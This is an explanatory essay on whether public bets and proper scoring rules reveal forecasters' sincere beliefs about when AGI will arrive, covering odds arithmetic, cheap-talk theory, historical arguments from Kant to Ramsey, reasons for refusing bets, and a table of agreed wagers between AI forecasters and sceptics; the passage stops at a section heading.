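# Public bets and proper scoring rules as tests of sincere belief about when AGI will arrive

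## What a stake on a forecast is meant to test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. There is no agreed test for it, so each forecast, survey and wager sets its own. Researchers, executives and commentators publish dates for its arrival, and critics often respond by challenging them to bet. The reasoning is that anyone can state a date for free, but someone who bets on a date they don't believe should expect to lose money. Some online communities treat betting on one's beliefs as a norm. LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning, has an entry on betting which holds that a person offered a bet should generally either accept it, because it makes money in expectation, or change their belief until it no longer would. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a more combative use, in which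 people offer a bet to "challenge a critic they view as insincere".

In June 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published his forecasts in a post titled *My AI Opinions*. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A reader replied that if AGI did arrive in 2027, knowledge-work employment should be collapsing by the end of that year. The reader argued that anyone who really believed the 25% figure should accept three-to-one odds on it, risking $1,000 to win $3,000.

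Alexander's three figures make up a timeline, meaning a person's probabilities for AGI arriving by each future date. People often shorten a timeline to its median year. His credence in a claim is the probability he actually assigns to it, whatever he publishes. His report is sincere if the published number equals his credence, though it may still be wrong. If he had published a different number for its effect on readers, he would have been posturing. The reader's offer was meant to find out whether he was sincere or posturing.

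### What a date can mean

Testing a forecast date requires knowing what the speaker meant by it. Someone who says "AGI by 2030" may mean the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. They may mean the mode, the single most likely year. Or they may be warning about an outcome they think is less likely than not.

An honest forecaster's median year for AGI can differ from the year they consider most likely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2027, 10% in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030, 8% in 2031 and 7% in 2032, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years and the possibility that it never comes. The most likely year is 2029, but the median is 2032, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Asked when AGI will arrive, this person can truthfully give either year and still refuse an even-money bet on AGI by the end of 2030, since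 they put that at 40%. Alexander's median is also later than his most likely year: his median is 2034, and his most likely scenario has AGI in 2031.

Max Harms explains in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), why the mode of a forecast tends to come before the median. A forecaster who builds a story by choosing the most plausible next event at each step leaves out wars, tariffs, scandals and new laws, because each is unlikely. Some surprises would speed up progress, but others could slow it by much more. The story without surprises is therefore more likely than any other single story, and AGI still arrives sooner in it than in most possible outcomes.

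Harms was discussing AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reported that Kokotajlo's median for the key event had already moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case, with roughly a one-in-five chance of things going that quickly, which the team did not feel safe ruling out. Used this way, the date is a warning, and a person can sincerely warn about 2027 while giving it a 20% chance, much as people insure houses that they do not expect to burn down.

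In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030 over those nine months, a revision of about two and a half years, but the change looks a year longer when measured from 2027. A reader who took 2027 for his confident prediction could easily have suspected him of claiming more than he believed, but only by misunderstanding which statistic he was giving.

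Often the speaker gives no probability at all. In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for current AI, offered to bet him $100,000. Marcus described the offer in an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. A Fortune article he wrote with a co-author (Marcus, 2022) then set the bet against what the pair considered a misleadingly rosy picture. The offer grew to $500,000. Two years later Musk said his guess was that AI smarter than any single human would "probably" exist around the end of 2025. Marcus offered $1 million against it, another sceptic raised the sum to $10 million, and Musk did not reply. His silence is hard to interpret, because "my guess" and "probably" suggest a credence somewhere above one half but do not fix the odds a sincere speaker ought to accept. Marcus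 himself wrote that in Musk's place he would not take the bet either.

### Sincerity, calibration and truth

People who demand a bet usually want to know whether the forecaster is sincere, whether the forecaster is well calibrated, and whether the forecast is true. A bet is suited to testing only sincerity, which is whether forecasters believe what they say. Forecasters are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often their claims turn out true, so that about a quarter of the claims they give a 25% chance come true. The forecast itself is true if AGI arrives by the stated date, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

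A sincere forecast can be inaccurate. In 2021 Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague and a highly ranked forecaster, put his median for AGI at around 2060. By July 2022 he had moved it to about 2050, writing that he and the wider crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on two standard tests of AI systems. Nothing in that history suggests he misreported his view in 2021. An insincere forecast can also be correct by luck, as it would be if someone who privately thinks AGI is decades off announced 2028 to raise money and AGI arrived that year.

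A stake bears directly on sincerity because the bettor accepts or refuses it before the outcome, based on what they believe at that moment. Settling the bet shows whether AGI arrived, which everyone would have learned anyway, but it shows very little about calibration. If 2027 ends without AGI, Alexander's 25% is not refuted, since he gave a 75% chance of that. Judging his calibration would take a long series of resolved forecasts, and the first arrival of AGI is one event. LessWrong's entry argues that real stakes push people to work out more precisely what they expect, so the prospect of a bet may indirectly improve a belief. But a careless belief passes the test just as well as a careful one if it is sincerely held.

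### Odds and the break-even probability

Odds turn a probability into terms that someone can accept or refuse. Suppose a bettor risks $100 to win $300 if AGI arrives by a given date. If the bettor's credence is p, the expected gain is 300p − 100(1 − p) dollars. This is zero when p is 25%, the break-even probability, which in general is the amount risked divided by the total of the amount risked and the amount to be won. The bet is attractive only to someone whose credence is above 25%. At 40%, the expected gain is $60. Someone who claims 25% but believes 5% would expect to lose $80 on average by accepting.

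The opponent risks $300 to win $100, which is a good bet only if the true chance of AGI is below 25%. So if both bettors care only about expected money, they will agree to these terms only if the opponent puts the chance below 25% and the other bettor puts it above.

The same arithmetic applies at long odds. Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI systems could perform eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage would give $20,000 to charity if he lost, and Marcus would give $2,000 if Brundage won. Brundage's break-even probability was 20,000 divided by 22,000, or about 91%. He and Marcus described the wager as "a trackable test of his previously stated views".

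At three-to-one odds, the bet offered to Alexander broke even at a probability of 25%, which matched his forecast for AGI by 2027. But the bet was on a collapse in employment, which he had treated separately. He gave only a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90% of them. If the two figures are independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by that takeover within three years is one in sixteen, about 6%. A collapse of that size by the end of 2027 would need a much shorter gap, so on his numbers it is even less likely. Alexander should therefore have turned the bet down even if he was sincere. His forecasts also assumed no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research, conditions that an ordinary bet on a date would not include.

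### Cheap talk and the separating test

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. A published AGI date is close to this, apart from its effects on reputation. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, explains that cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, a possible outcome in which messages are uninformative. This is sometimes the only equilibrium, for example when the speaker wants the same response from the listener whatever the truth is. A donor therefore has no reason to rely on the AGI date in a proposal from a fundraiser who wants the grant whether AGI is five years away or fifty. Cheap talk can carry information when the interests of speaker and listener overlap to some degree. A researcher deciding with a colleague which project to start, for instance, has good reason to give an honest date. Farrell and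 Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that costless talk is never credible and the assumption that it generally works well. An AGI date without a stake is therefore weak evidence of belief, and how weak depends on the speaker and the audience.

A costly signal costs more to send if the sender is insincere. Suppose two people announce a 25% chance of AGI by some date, but one of them privately believes the chance is 5%. Suppose each is then offered a slightly generous bet, risking $100 to win $400, which breaks even at 20%. The sincere speaker expects to gain $25, while the pretender expects to lose $75. If the sincere speaker accepts and the pretender declines, the offer has worked as a separating test. Truthcoin, a proposed decentralised prediction market mentioned in LessWrong's entry, adopted the slogan "Making cheap talk expensive", which describes this aim fairly well.

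The test fails when both people respond the same way, because an observer then can't tell which of them is sincere. Both may accept if being believed is worth more than $75 to the pretender, as it could easily be for someone with a large audience. Both may also refuse, since a sincere person can have other reasons to avoid a wager, such as doubt that the opponent will pay.

### Why a speaker might shade a date

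People can have motives to give AGI dates earlier or later than they believe. An early date draws attention, makes a company's product look imminent to investors, and adds urgency to appeals for safety funding or regulation. Early dates can also come from selection, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Lifland recorded that in 2021 he discounted the views of people in AI and AI safety because he thought they were biased toward, or selected for, short timelines. With selection, their dates would be early on average even if everyone reported them sincerely, and all of them would be willing to bet if challenged.

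Forecasting a late date looks more respectable and causes less alarm, and Alexander is unusually candid about this pull. He says he sides with Lifland's later numbers over Kokotajlo's earlier ones partly because he agrees more with Lifland's general view, and partly "for cowardly Outside View reasons" (the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases usually go). He says his ten-year median for AI's spread through the economy probably won't make the experts shout at him too hard. On the separate question of AI catastrophe, he publishes 20%, but says his real figure is a few points higher or lower depending on whether there is a pause, and that critics dislike numbers as specific as 18%.

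The cautious timeline may simply be his credence, since moving toward the views of informed people is often a sensible way to form a belief. Rounding to 20% does fit the definition of posturing, but he declares it openly, and the change is too small for a bet to detect. Staking $100 to win $400 breaks even at 20%. Someone who really held 18% would lose $10 on average by taking that bet, and most people would accept a loss that small to avoid an argument.

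In economists' models, speakers who want to look expert often slant their reports toward what the audience already believes. Hörner and Onuchic (2026) summarise this literature on "reputational herding" in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*. None of these models concerns AGI, but if the mechanism carries over, the same forecaster would shade their forecast later for an audience that expects AGI in fifty years and earlier for colleagues who expect it in three. In some of the models the paper cites, speakers instead exaggerate how far their views are from the audience's.

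Fear of visible failure is another reason for caution. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models advisers who avoid recommending risks because a public failure would damage their reputation for ability. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) cites earlier work in which career concerns distort professional advice even when the audience later observes the truth, so being able to check a forecast once its date arrives may not discipline every forecaster.

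Hörner and Onuchic also describe a situation in which an expert has reason to be honest even with no money at stake. A judge with some rough information of her own must choose between the expert and an uninformed quack, both of whom want to be chosen. In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth. This requires her to favour the more extreme message when both fit what she knows, because otherwise a moderate, safe message has the advantage. If she flips a coin instead, the expert is again tempted to lean toward her prior view. The basic model assumes the expert has perfect knowledge, which nobody forecasting AGI has, but the result also holds in an extension where the expert is merely better informed. Real audiences may not reward speakers in this way, and would have some trouble telling whether they did.

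### Two kinds of remedy

The alternative to relying on the audience is to attach payments to the forecast, and there are two main ways to do it. One is a bet, which needs an opponent who disagrees, accepts the same written test of what counts as AGI, and can be trusted to pay years later. Some people are willing to take the other side. When a link to *AI 2027* appeared on the EA Forum, a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. The reader conceded that the offer would not work for people certain that doom or utopia would follow soon after AGI, because the winnings might be worthless to them. The speaker's answer to such an offer shows only whether their credence is above or below the break-even probability, and it shows that only if they considered nothing but expected money.

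A proper scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment from their stated probability and the eventual outcome, so that they maximise their expected score by stating their actual credence. A forecaster who holds 18% therefore has a reason to write exactly 18%, although the reward for doing so instead of writing 20% may be very small. Unlike a bet, a scoring rule needs no opponent, but it does need someone, such as a research funder or an employer, who is willing to pay to learn what the forecaster thinks. In a bet, the loser pays, and the sceptic has their own reason to make the offer.

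## What a bet reveals about what the bettor believes

The argument for betting as a test of belief is that people avoid bets they expect to lose money on. Anyone who accepts a bet must therefore think the event at least as likely as the break-even probability, and anyone who declines a bet that would be profitable on their own published figure can't really hold that figure. Suppose a commentator publishes a 35% chance of AGI by 2030, and a critic offers to pay $300 if it arrives in return for $100 if it doesn't. At 35%, the commentator would gain $40 on average. If the commentator accepts, the critic learns that the commentator's credence is at least 25%. If the commentator declines, the critic concludes that the 35% was posturing.

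Accepting a bet supports a much safer conclusion about a person's beliefs than refusing one does. Inferring belief from acceptance only requires assuming that people avoid bets they expect to lose, which most people do most of the time. Inferring insincerity from refusal requires assuming that people take every bet they expect to profit from, which few people do.

### From Kant to Ramsey

The idea that a bet tests belief goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who in his *Critique of Pure Reason* called betting the usual touchstone of firm belief. Kant observed that a man who speaks with complete assurance may willingly stake one ducat but balk at ten, when he realizes he could be wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan, who advocates betting, quoted the passage approvingly on Econlib. Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager?*, explains that the passage belongs to a discussion of three stages of taking something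 to be true: having an opinion, believing and knowing.

John Maynard Keynes had argued that most probabilities have no numerical value. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey replied in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, that one can measure a person's degree of belief by proposing a bet and finding the lowest odds they will accept. He thought this method fundamentally sound but inexact, because extra money matters less to people the more they have, and because some people enjoy the excitement of betting and others dislike it. Offering the bet may also change the person's opinion, much as a charge placed in an electric field to measure it will disturb the field.

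His remedy was to replace money with whatever the person values. Suppose someone is indifferent between keeping things as they are and taking a gamble that leads to a good outcome if a claim is true and a bad outcome if it is false. Their degree of belief in the claim is then

(value of things as they are − value of the bad outcome) ÷ (value of the good outcome − value of the bad outcome).

If every dollar is worth the same to a bettor, a bet that risks $100 to win $300 has a break-even probability of 100 ÷ (300 + 100), or 25%. If not, the value of each outcome to the bettor has to be measured another way. Ramsey built a scale of value from gambles on claims whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself, such as how a coin lands. Unlike a coin toss, the arrival of AGI could change what the winnings are worth. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) treats this kind of dependence as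 the main problem in identifying beliefs from preferences.

Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory in Italy, and economists later built their standard account of choice under uncertainty on this work. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) quotes a definition of probability as "a rate at which an individual is willing to bet". Under that definition, bets necessarily show beliefs. In practice, a commentator's response to a bet on when AGI will arrive may not show what they believe, because it can also depend on the terms offered, their reputation and their finances.

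### The tax on bullshit

The current argument about public betting developed among a few economists who blog. In 2012 the forecaster Nate Silver, then writing for the New York Times, gave Barack Obama a high probability of re-election and offered a critic a bet on it. The newspaper's public editor objected. Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tyler Cowen, defended Silver in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). As in the separating test, he argued that willingness to bet signals honest belief because a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest speaker.

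In *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), Tabarrok also pointed out that a tax on something reduces its supply. People who know they may have to bet think harder and speak more precisely, so they produce less bullshit. He said that small bets change what people say, and gave this as one reason prediction markets work well even at low stakes, though he cited no particular study.

In a 2021 post on Econlib, Caplan wrote that bets clarify what people are claiming and make it more expensive to be wrong, and that a long record of winning is a strong sign of good judgement. He added that people who turn down every bet know "deep down" that they are ignorant. He wants betting to be the norm because he believes frivolous thinkers vastly outnumber serious ones and drown them out. In *The Silence of the Bets*, he described betting as a clear dividing line between the two. He has also published a Bettor's Oath,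 in which he promises not to shame the people he beats.

### What an accepted bet bounds

At best, accepting a bet sets a lower bound on the bettor's credence in the outcome he backs. Caplan expected his betting record to reach 22 wins out of 22 in January 2021. A reader remarked that he mostly backs the status quo and finds people who will give him even odds. If so, his bets show that he thought each outcome he backed was more likely than not, but they don't show whether his credence was 55% or 95%.

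A second offer can supply the other limit. Someone who will risk $100 to win $300 but won't risk $100 to win $200 has a credence between 25% and 33%, assuming that only expected money matters to them. Public challenges over AGI usually involve only one offer, so an exaggeration goes unnoticed if the published and private probabilities are on the same side of the break-even probability. The commentator who published 35% could privately believe 26%, accept three-to-one odds, and still appear sincere.

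The critic could detect smaller exaggerations by setting the odds closer to the published figure, but sincere commentators would then have little reason to accept. At two-to-one, the commentator who holds 26% would lose $22 on average on a $100 stake and has reason to decline. But a sincere commentator who holds 35% would now gain only $5 on average, which is hardly worth the time it takes to negotiate terms.

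Tabarrok proposed that Silver be willing to back either candidate at the odds his model gave, which were between three and four to one on Obama. At three to one, backing Obama means risking $300 to win $100, and backing his opponent, Mitt Romney, means risking $100 to win $300. Suppose Silver had published a 75% chance of an Obama win while privately believing the chance was 60%. By his private estimate, the Obama bet would lose him $60 on average and the Romney bet would gain him $60. A critic who thought 75% too high would bet on Romney and leave Silver with Obama, so the exaggeration would cost Silver money.

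Tabarrok suggested letting a coin choose the side, or having the newspaper stake part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him only after the election. This removes any interest Silver might have in who wins, which was the objection Tabarrok was answering. Tabarrok also thought it would make Silver care about accuracy, but it wouldn't, because a random choice makes the $60 loss and the $60 gain equally likely. Silver would expect to break even whatever number he published. The bet tests sincerity only if the critic chooses the side.

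### Hedges

The blogger and economist Noah Smith, who likes the idea of making people bet, showed how a single wager can mislead. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) he described a bet with the economist Brad DeLong on whether US inflation would exceed 5% by July 2015. DeLong gave him 50-to-1 odds, with pizza dinners as the stake. An observer who saw only this would infer that Smith put the chance of high inflation above about 2%. But Smith had also made the opposite bet with another commentator, Patrick Chovanec, and had given Chovanec 25-to-1. The notes in *Betting odds* (2015) work out the payoffs, which in pizza dinners are:

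| | Inflation above 5% | Inflation stays below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bet with DeLong | +50 | −1 |
| Bet with Chovanec | −25 | +1 |
| Smith's total | +25 | 0 |

Smith could not lose, and he concluded that his bet with DeLong revealed "nothing whatsoever" about his beliefs. He had made it largely to publicise how low inflation was and to have an excuse to visit a favourite pizzeria. He made the second bet to write blog posts about it.

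An observer who sees both bets can still learn a little about what the bettor believes. The bettor comes out ahead on average in the Chovanec bet only if the chance of high inflation is below about 3.8%. Someone who thought the chance was 50% would expect to lose twelve dinners by offering Chovanec those odds, and would do much better with the DeLong bet alone. The two bets together are therefore hard to reconcile with a high credence, but they easily fit a low one. Someone who gave high inflation a 1% chance, and had already promised Chovanec 25 dinners, might take DeLong's odds purely as insurance. The DeLong bet would then suggest a credence above 2%, even though the real one was 1%. A hedge can make a credence appear to be on the wrong side of the break-even probability, and an observer needs to know the bettor's other commitments to spot it.

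A bet can also hedge against an outcome that affects the bettor in other ways. Smith said he might bet on Sarah Palin becoming president to console himself if she won. In LessWrong's discussion of Smith's post, a commenter recalled that Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes so that he would win something if his years of work on them turned out to be wasted. If black holes did exist, he would be too proud of the work to mind losing. With AGI, a translator who fears for her income could sensibly bet on an early date that she thinks unlikely, and an employee whose wealth is tied up in an AI company could bet against an early date that he expects.

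### Portfolios and personality

Cowen made a more general claim in a tweet that Smith quoted with approval: "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing". If overall exposure matters most, an observer should look at everything a person has at risk. Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that we can find out what people really think by looking at whom they married, how much they spend and how they use their time. Ramsey had made a related remark, that a person who walks to the station is betting that a train will run.

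Caplan replied in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that nobody can do what Cowen recommends and infer people's beliefs from their investments. Neither Cowen nor Smith could tell from a stranger's investments what the stranger believes about inflation, let alone economic policy. Most people also leave their investments alone for years while their opinions change. Caplan argued that people keep separate mental accounts and think much harder about inflation when they bet on it than when they choose a pension fund. So the way to learn what someone believes about a question is to press them to bet on it.

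Cowen used the point about inertia to argue that a small bet needn't reveal what the bettor believes. If people rarely adjust their portfolios, a wide range of portfolios must be about equally good for them, and a small bet keeps them within that range. They can therefore bet for fun or to show loyalty, much as they might cheer for a basketball player. This is a fair point about small stakes, but in *Must you bet your views?* (2009) he had written that his own buy-and-hold investments didn't necessarily reflect his views on any given day, and he defended this separation as a legitimate kind of mental accounting. If so, his portfolio is a poor guide to his beliefs.

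Tabarrok has an objection to portfolios that doesn't depend on psychology: there are far more possible futures than assets to buy, so investments can express only a few coarse beliefs. A personal bet creates a new asset that usually has no equivalent elsewhere, which also makes it hard to hedge exactly. For example, he once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, a bet nobody could offset on a stock exchange. Caplan had argued similarly in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that an index fund is one wager on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and much else, while a bet can cover a single question.

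No stock pays out if and only if AGI arrives by 2030. Someone who expects it by then might buy stock in chip makers, but the price may already include what other investors expect. Caplan used this argument in 2021 against what he calls Cowen's "nuclear option", which is to ask why a person with such foresight doesn't run a successful hedge fund. A forecaster can be right that unemployment will fall to 4% and have no reason to buy shares, because the market may already agree. But the forecaster can still profit by betting on unemployment itself against someone who disagrees.

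On a single disputed claim, Caplan and Tabarrok have the better case. Of the choices Cowen points to, how people spend their time and careers is better evidence of what they believe about AGI than an index fund is. A person who leaves a secure job to work on preparing for early AGI has given up far more than most bettors stake. But the new job may also be interesting or well paid, and no job has odds attached, so an observer can't infer a probability from the choice.

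### Stake size, patience and feeling competent

Suppose someone has $50,000 and values money logarithmically, a common assumption in economics under which a 1% change in wealth matters equally at any level of wealth. A bet of $100 to win $300 breaks even for them at just over 25%, almost the same as for someone who cared only about expected dollars. If they risk $10,000 to win $30,000, the odds are the same but the break-even probability rises to 32%. At $25,000 to win $75,000, it is 43%. Someone who sincerely believes the probability is 35% would therefore take the first two bets and refuse the third. Similarly, a man with only twenty ducats might refuse to bet ten on something he firmly believes, though Kant took such a refusal as a sign of doubt.

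Risk aversion of this kind is a poor excuse for refusing small bets. In 2000 Matthew Rabin proved that, under the standard theory, anyone risk-averse enough to refuse small favourable gambles would have to be absurdly averse to large ones, a result that *Calibrating the Subjective* calls a "striking pathology". When a well-paid professional declines a $100 bet, the reason must be something else, perhaps a dislike of losing or the bother of betting. A critic can therefore remove the excuse by keeping the stake small. But a small stake also costs a pretender little, and pride or amusement can easily outweigh it. A reader of *The Silence of the Bets* doubted that a $1,000 bet by a highly paid academic counted as serious.

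The length of the bet also matters. Suppose both sides hand their stakes to a third party for ten years and earn no interest. A bettor who stakes $100 to win a $400 pot gives up the $148 that the stake would have grown to if invested elsewhere at 4% a year. The break-even probability is then 37%, although the odds alone imply 25%. A sincere forecaster who puts the probability at 35% should refuse the bet.

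People's confidence in their own expertise also affects which bets they accept. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people who consider themselves knowledgeable would rather bet on their own judgement than on a chance event they think equally likely. In one study, participants predicted American football games over five weeks, then chose between backing their pick and entering a lottery with the same chance of winning. When they put that chance at 50% or more, those who felt they knew more about a game tended to back their pick. People paid a premium to bet on their judgement, and Heath and Tversky questioned whether one can infer beliefs from choices between bets at all. AI researchers may therefore accept odds on AGI that are slightly worse than their credence justifies, while a well-read outsider with the same credence may turn down slightly favourable odds.

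### When the offer itself is evidence

Ramsey worried that proposing a bet to someone changes their opinion. For example, suppose a stranger flips a fair coin, looks at it, and offers to bet at even money that it came up heads. The other person thought heads was 50% likely before the offer but should now refuse, because the stranger would be unlikely to offer the bet after seeing tails. Refusing is consistent with LessWrong's rule that a person should either accept a bet or change the belief that makes it attractive. But the belief that changed was about this one flip, so the refusal isn't evidence that the person doubts the coin is fair.

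A forecaster may decline a bet on AGI that looks favorable at her stated probability, because the critic offering it may have noticed a loophole in the written test or have inside knowledge of a delay. A small suspicion is enough to change the decision. Suppose she gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the deadline and is offered three-to-one odds, which break even at 25%. If she thinks the critic was one and a half times as likely to make the offer when she would lose as when she would win, her chance of winning falls to 22%, so she can decline the bet and still believe the chance of AGI by the deadline is 30%.

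This defence is strong against strangers who write their own terms or people who work inside AI companies, but weak against a well-known sceptic. Someone who has argued for years that AGI is decades away reveals nothing new by offering to bet on it, and the forecaster presumably considered those arguments before publishing a number. The person offering can also be bluffing, expecting the other to back down.

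### What a refusal shows

In a December 2024 post on Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner gives several reasons a person might decline a bet. He has little use for small sums at his age and hates aggravation. If he won $50 from a friend, he would feel bad for the friend, and a stranger might not pay. Hostile readers would bombard him with further challenges, many too vague to settle, and taunt him if he refused. Larger sums would be his wife's money too, and she would not enjoy watching him lose thousands of dollars on politics. He also thinks much of what economists try to forecast can't be forecast, and that betting encourages them to compete at it.

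Sumner is a useful test of whether refusing to bet shows insincerity, because he published probabilities and didn't bet on them. Before the 2024 US election, he gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning and a 50% chance of winning the popular vote. He recalls that betting markets put those chances at 60 to 65% and 25 to 30%. At those prices, a $100 bet on Trump winning the popular vote had an expected profit of $67 to $100 by Sumner's own estimate. He didn't bet because he couldn't face learning how the markets worked and setting up an account. If refusing to bet always showed insincerity, Sumner would count as insincere for avoiding an hour or two of paperwork.

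Others have added reasons for refusing a bet that have nothing to do with money. Readers of Cowen's 2009 post mentioned recovering addicts and people with religious objections to gambling. Silver's employer thought his bet improper, and if he had been more obedient, he would never have offered it, even with the same beliefs. Cowen argued that a blogger with opinions on hundreds of topics could reasonably turn down every bet if hundreds of readers wanted one. There may also be a financial reason to refuse, because a believer can sometimes get better odds elsewhere. A reader of Econlib (2013) pointed out that someone who believed in September 2012 that Romney would win would have been foolish to take even money from a friend when the market Intrade paid more.

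The terms of a bet sometimes don't match what the person being challenged has claimed. The Obama administration had projected that real GDP in 2013 would be 15.6% above its 2008 level, and the economist Greg Mankiw challenged Paul Krugman to bet that it would be. When Cowen wrote about the challenge, one reader objected that Krugman had been arguing that Obama's stimulus was much too small, which implied that he expected growth to fall short. If the reader was right, Krugman had never endorsed the projection he was asked to bet on. A similar mismatch arises with AGI forecasts when a critic replaces the speaker's definition of AGI with one that is easier to check.

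A refusal to bet is weaker evidence of insincerity the more often sincere people refuse. Suppose an observer gives a commentator a 50% chance of being sincere rather than posturing, and expects 70% of sincere people to turn down a given offer, for reasons like Sumner's, and 95% of posturers to do the same. A refusal then lowers the chance of sincerity to 42%, and an acceptance raises it to 86%. These rates are invented, but refusal is common, so an acceptance is probably stronger evidence than a refusal. When someone asked why the advocates of betting don't bet more, Caplan answered in a tweet quoted on Econlib (2013) that getting people who are wrong to bet "is like pulling teeth". He took their reluctance as a sign that they were wrong, but it shows very little if people who are right are nearly as reluctant.

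The same calculation gives a different answer for a forecaster who regularly bets on elections and is offered a small bet on AGI at generous odds, with a third party holding the stakes and the forecaster's own definition in the contract. If only 20% of sincere people in that position would refuse and 80% of posturers would, a refusal lowers the probability that the forecaster is sincere from 50% to 20%. Caplan is harshest on people who refuse all bets, but their refusals are the least informative, because they would have refused whatever they believed. A refusal is much more informative when it comes from someone who bets on everything except their headline claim. Even then, it may mean only that the published figure was somewhat high, and the forecaster could still believe there is a substantial chance of AGI.

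In *Some points on betting*, the economist Eli Dourado accepted that people's fortunes already depend too much on their own success, so betting on their own opinions adds to a risk they should be reducing. He still thought the expected winnings should often outweigh this risk, so refusing a bet remains some evidence about what a person believes. He also warned that a norm of betting probably frightens people into repeating conventional views, since nobody challenges those. On AGI, the pressure to bet would fall on whoever's forecast is furthest from the audience's view, which may be 2028 or 2080.

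A sincere person who dislikes the terms of a bet can propose terms they would accept. A reader of Cowen's post suggested that if 15.6% was too high a bar, Krugman could propose one he thought attainable, such as 8%. Someone who means what they say can easily make a counter-offer, and it gives the critic new odds or a new test to accept or refuse. This option doesn't help someone like Sumner, who doesn't want to bet on any terms, or anyone with a religious objection to betting. For others, a counter-offer is better evidence of sincerity than a bare refusal, provided they would go through with the bet if the critic accepted.

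## The wagers agreed between AI forecasters and sceptics

Some forecasters and sceptics have agreed the terms of bets with each other. A public challenge, such as deBoer's *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, commits only the person who makes it. In the agreed bets described here, the loser pays once the outcome is clear, but in bets on human extinction the sceptic pays first.

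Each pair of bettors wagered on something easier to check than the arrival of AGI, and wrote a resolution criterion, a test that decides who has won. In the oldest bet, from 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000, with the winnings going to charity. In a Turing test, judges hold typed conversations with a computer and with people and try to identify the computer. Kurzweil and Kapor required three judges to interview each candidate for two hours, so a chatbot that passes for human for only a few minutes would not win Kurzweil the bet.

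In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A grades on five of six of Caplan's economics exams by early 2029. Within three months Caplan reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had earned an A on one of the exams. The two bet on economic growth later that year, and Caplan made another growth bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

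Barnett had been on the sceptical side in 2022, when he and Tamay Besiroglu bet against two LessWrong users, Tomás B. and Nathan Helm-Burger. In 2025 the AI Futures Project bet with two critics of its scenario, Diego Basch and Jan Kulveit. In the largest of these wagers, made in August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet on explosive growth against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

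The table lists the terms of the main bets. The believer is named first and wins if AI advances quickly. The break-even probability is the believer's.

| Believer v sceptic | Agreed | Believer wins if | Deadline | Believer's stake v sceptic's | Break-even | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil v Kapor | 2002 | A computer passes their Turing test | 2029 | $10,000 v $10,000 | 50% | Open |
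| Tomás B. v Barnett and Besiroglu | April 2022 | AI passes at least two of seven milestones | 1 January 2026 | $500 v $500 | 50% | Sceptics conceded in 2023 |
| Helm-Burger v Barnett and Besiroglu | April 2022 | Same seven milestones | 1 January 2030 | $1,500 v $500 | 75% | Sceptics conceded in 2023 |
| Barnett v Caplan | July 2023 | World output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in one year | 1 January 2043 | $500 v $2,000, in S&P 500 shares | 20% | Open |
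| Brundage v Marcus | December 2024 | AI can do eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | $20,000 v $2,000, to charity | 91% | Open |
| Karnofsky v Caplan | Mid-2020s | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half | End of 2044 | $1,000 v $5,000 | 17% | Open |
| AI Futures Project v Basch | Spring 2025 | AI reaches the "superhuman coder" milestone | End of 2028 | $100 v $100 | 50% | Open |
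| AI Futures Project v Kulveit | Spring 2025 | *AI 2027* is as accurate as an older scenario | April 2028 | $100 v $800, as published | 11% | Open |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v Moll and Ho | August 2026 | US output per person rises 15% above its previous peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 v $240,000 | 20% | Open |

### The benchmark bet that the sceptics conceded early

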